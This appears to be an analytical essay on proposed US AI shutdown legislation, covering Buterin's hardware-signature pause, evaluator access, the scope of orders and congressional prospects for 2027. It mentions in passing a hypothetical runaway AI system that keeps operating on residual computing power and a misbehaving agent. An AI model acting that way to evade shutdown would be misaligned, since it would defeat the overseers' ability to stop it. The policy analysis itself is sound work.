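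Protection against favouritism addresses the main weakness in the triggers of the AI Kill Switch Act. Officials would have to apply the same published test to every developer, so anyone could see when they made an exception. This would have made it harder to stop Fable 5 while similar models stayed on sale, and harder to spare a company that the government had sponsored. Anthropic would benefit from the rule because it has quarrelled with the government, and as a large developer it could afford the tests more easily than a small competitor. These interests don't make the proposal wrong, but they are reasons to check how much the tests would cost a newcomer.

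People outside the government could help supply the evidence. Amodei later published a plan for developing AI responsibly, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, responded that OpenAI too would give independent evaluators "employee-like access", Giella reports. Congress could require a finding from such evaluators before an order took effect, or within a few days afterwards, so that an official could not declare an incident on his word alone. The companies should not choose and pay the evaluators.

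The legal scholars Lisa Klaassen and Kevin Frazier (2026), in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, object that lawmakers have left it dangerously unclear who would use a kill switch, what it would shut off and when its use would be justified. Lieu's bill is clear on who decides but much less clear on the other two points. A shutdown order applies to a "covered technology", but many products may run on one model, so an order aimed at a single misbehaving agent could also stop a hospital's record system and a school's tutoring software. The proportionality rule would push officials towards a narrower order, if the company could carry one out.

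The British government has refused to take similar powers, but the Civil Contingencies Act 2004 already lets ministers make emergency regulations in a wide range of disasters. These regulations lapse after 30 days, or sooner if Parliament does not approve them within a week. The American bill lacks limits of this kind. However, ministers did not use the act during Covid-19 and relied mainly on public health law, which involved Parliament less. A government that refuses a narrow AI power may therefore still improvise, and good limits in one law will not help if ministers find another more convenient.

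### A pause that applies to everyone

Legal limits depend on officials and judges respecting them. In January 2025 Vitalik Buterin proposed a limit that engineers would build into the computers themselves. The same mechanism would make the deep worldwide cut in computing power that he wants to have ready for a critical moment.

1. Manufacturers put a secure component into industrial-scale AI hardware, leaving ordinary laptops alone.
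2. Once a week the hardware needs fresh digital signatures from three international bodies, at least one of them without military ties.
3. The signatures are the same for every machine, so the bodies cannot authorise one machine without authorising all of them.
4. If the signatures stop, all the machines stop.

The third step matters most to the loaded-weapon argument. A president who captured one of the bodies could not use it to shut down a critic's servers without also shutting down those of his own government and friends. An abuse would hurt so many people that it would meet immediate resistance, and a small developer with unpopular customers would have the same protection as the biggest company. No written limit in Lieu's bill protects as well against selective use.

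The design does not prevent every abuse. The machines keep running only if all three bodies sign, so whoever controlled any one body could threaten the world's economy by stopping them. If each body had a 5 per cent chance of wrongly withholding its signature in a given period, independently of the others, the chance of a needless pause would be about 14 per cent. If two signatures were enough, that chance would fall to about 0.7 per cent, because two bodies would have to withhold theirs to cause a pause. But a justified pause would also become less likely. If each body had an 80 per cent chance of recognising a genuine danger, the chance of a pause would fall from 99 per cent to 90 per cent.

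Those numbers hold only if the bodies judge independently, which is doubtful for institutions that depend on the same few powerful governments. The protection also depends on the hardware keeping its original design. A government with authority over a chip manufacturer could order it to make the next generation of chips respond to separate signatures for each machine, so that the global pause could be used against chosen machines. Countries that made their own chips could leave the component out.

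Buterin's pause would work poorly in an emergency that develops in hours. Machines would keep running until their current signatures expired, which could take up to a week, and a runaway system might need only the small share of computing power that remained. The pause is better suited to slowing the whole industry at a dangerous stage. Governments would also keep their existing powers, so a president who wanted to stop one company could use export law instead.

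### Prospects in the Congress that meets in January 2027

Congress has passed none of these bills. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday* that when Kennedy was preparing his bill, the Senate also had before it a proposal by Bernie Sanders to ban superintelligence and a safety bill from Josh Hawley, and that senators expected none of them to advance. Kennedy said afterwards that there was "no appetite" among Republican senators for doing anything about AI. Bills that haven't passed lapse when this Congress ends in early January, so the sponsors will have to reintroduce them.

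Democrats will then control both chambers. They generally favour heavier AI regulation than Republicans do, although both parties are divided (Touchberry, 2026, *Congress faces AI test as debate explodes over industry regulation*). Giella reports that Trump promised before the midterm elections to become "Mr. Veto" if Republicans lost their majority, though AI is one of the few subjects on which the parties cooperate. Steinhauser expects AI safety to be a bipartisan effort and says that 81 per cent of voters in his group's polling wanted candidates who supported it. The Stop Rogue AI Act, from New York Republican Mike Lawler and New Jersey Democrat Josh Gottheimer, might be easier to pass. It would direct the government's standards institute to write guidelines for identifying AI agents, monitoring them and revoking their access, but would create no new authority to order a shutdown.

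The threat of a veto affects what a shutdown law contains as well as whether it passes. A president has little reason to veto a bill that gives his own Homeland Security Secretary a new power, but good reason to veto one that ends his orders after three weeks or stops him from using export law. Democrats who distrust Trump will want those limits. The most likely outcomes for 2027 are therefore no shutdown law or one with weak limits.

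A serious AI incident could break the deadlock within weeks. Congress passed the penalties for violating Roosevelt's exclusion order twelve days after Stimson requested them, and it passed the 2008 bank rescue two weeks after Paulson asked for it. Legislators in a hurry would probably start from an existing text, and the AI Kill Switch Act is the most complete one available. If its sponsors add an expiry date and make it the only lawful route to a shutdown when they reintroduce it, those limits would be more likely to survive than limits first proposed during the crisis.
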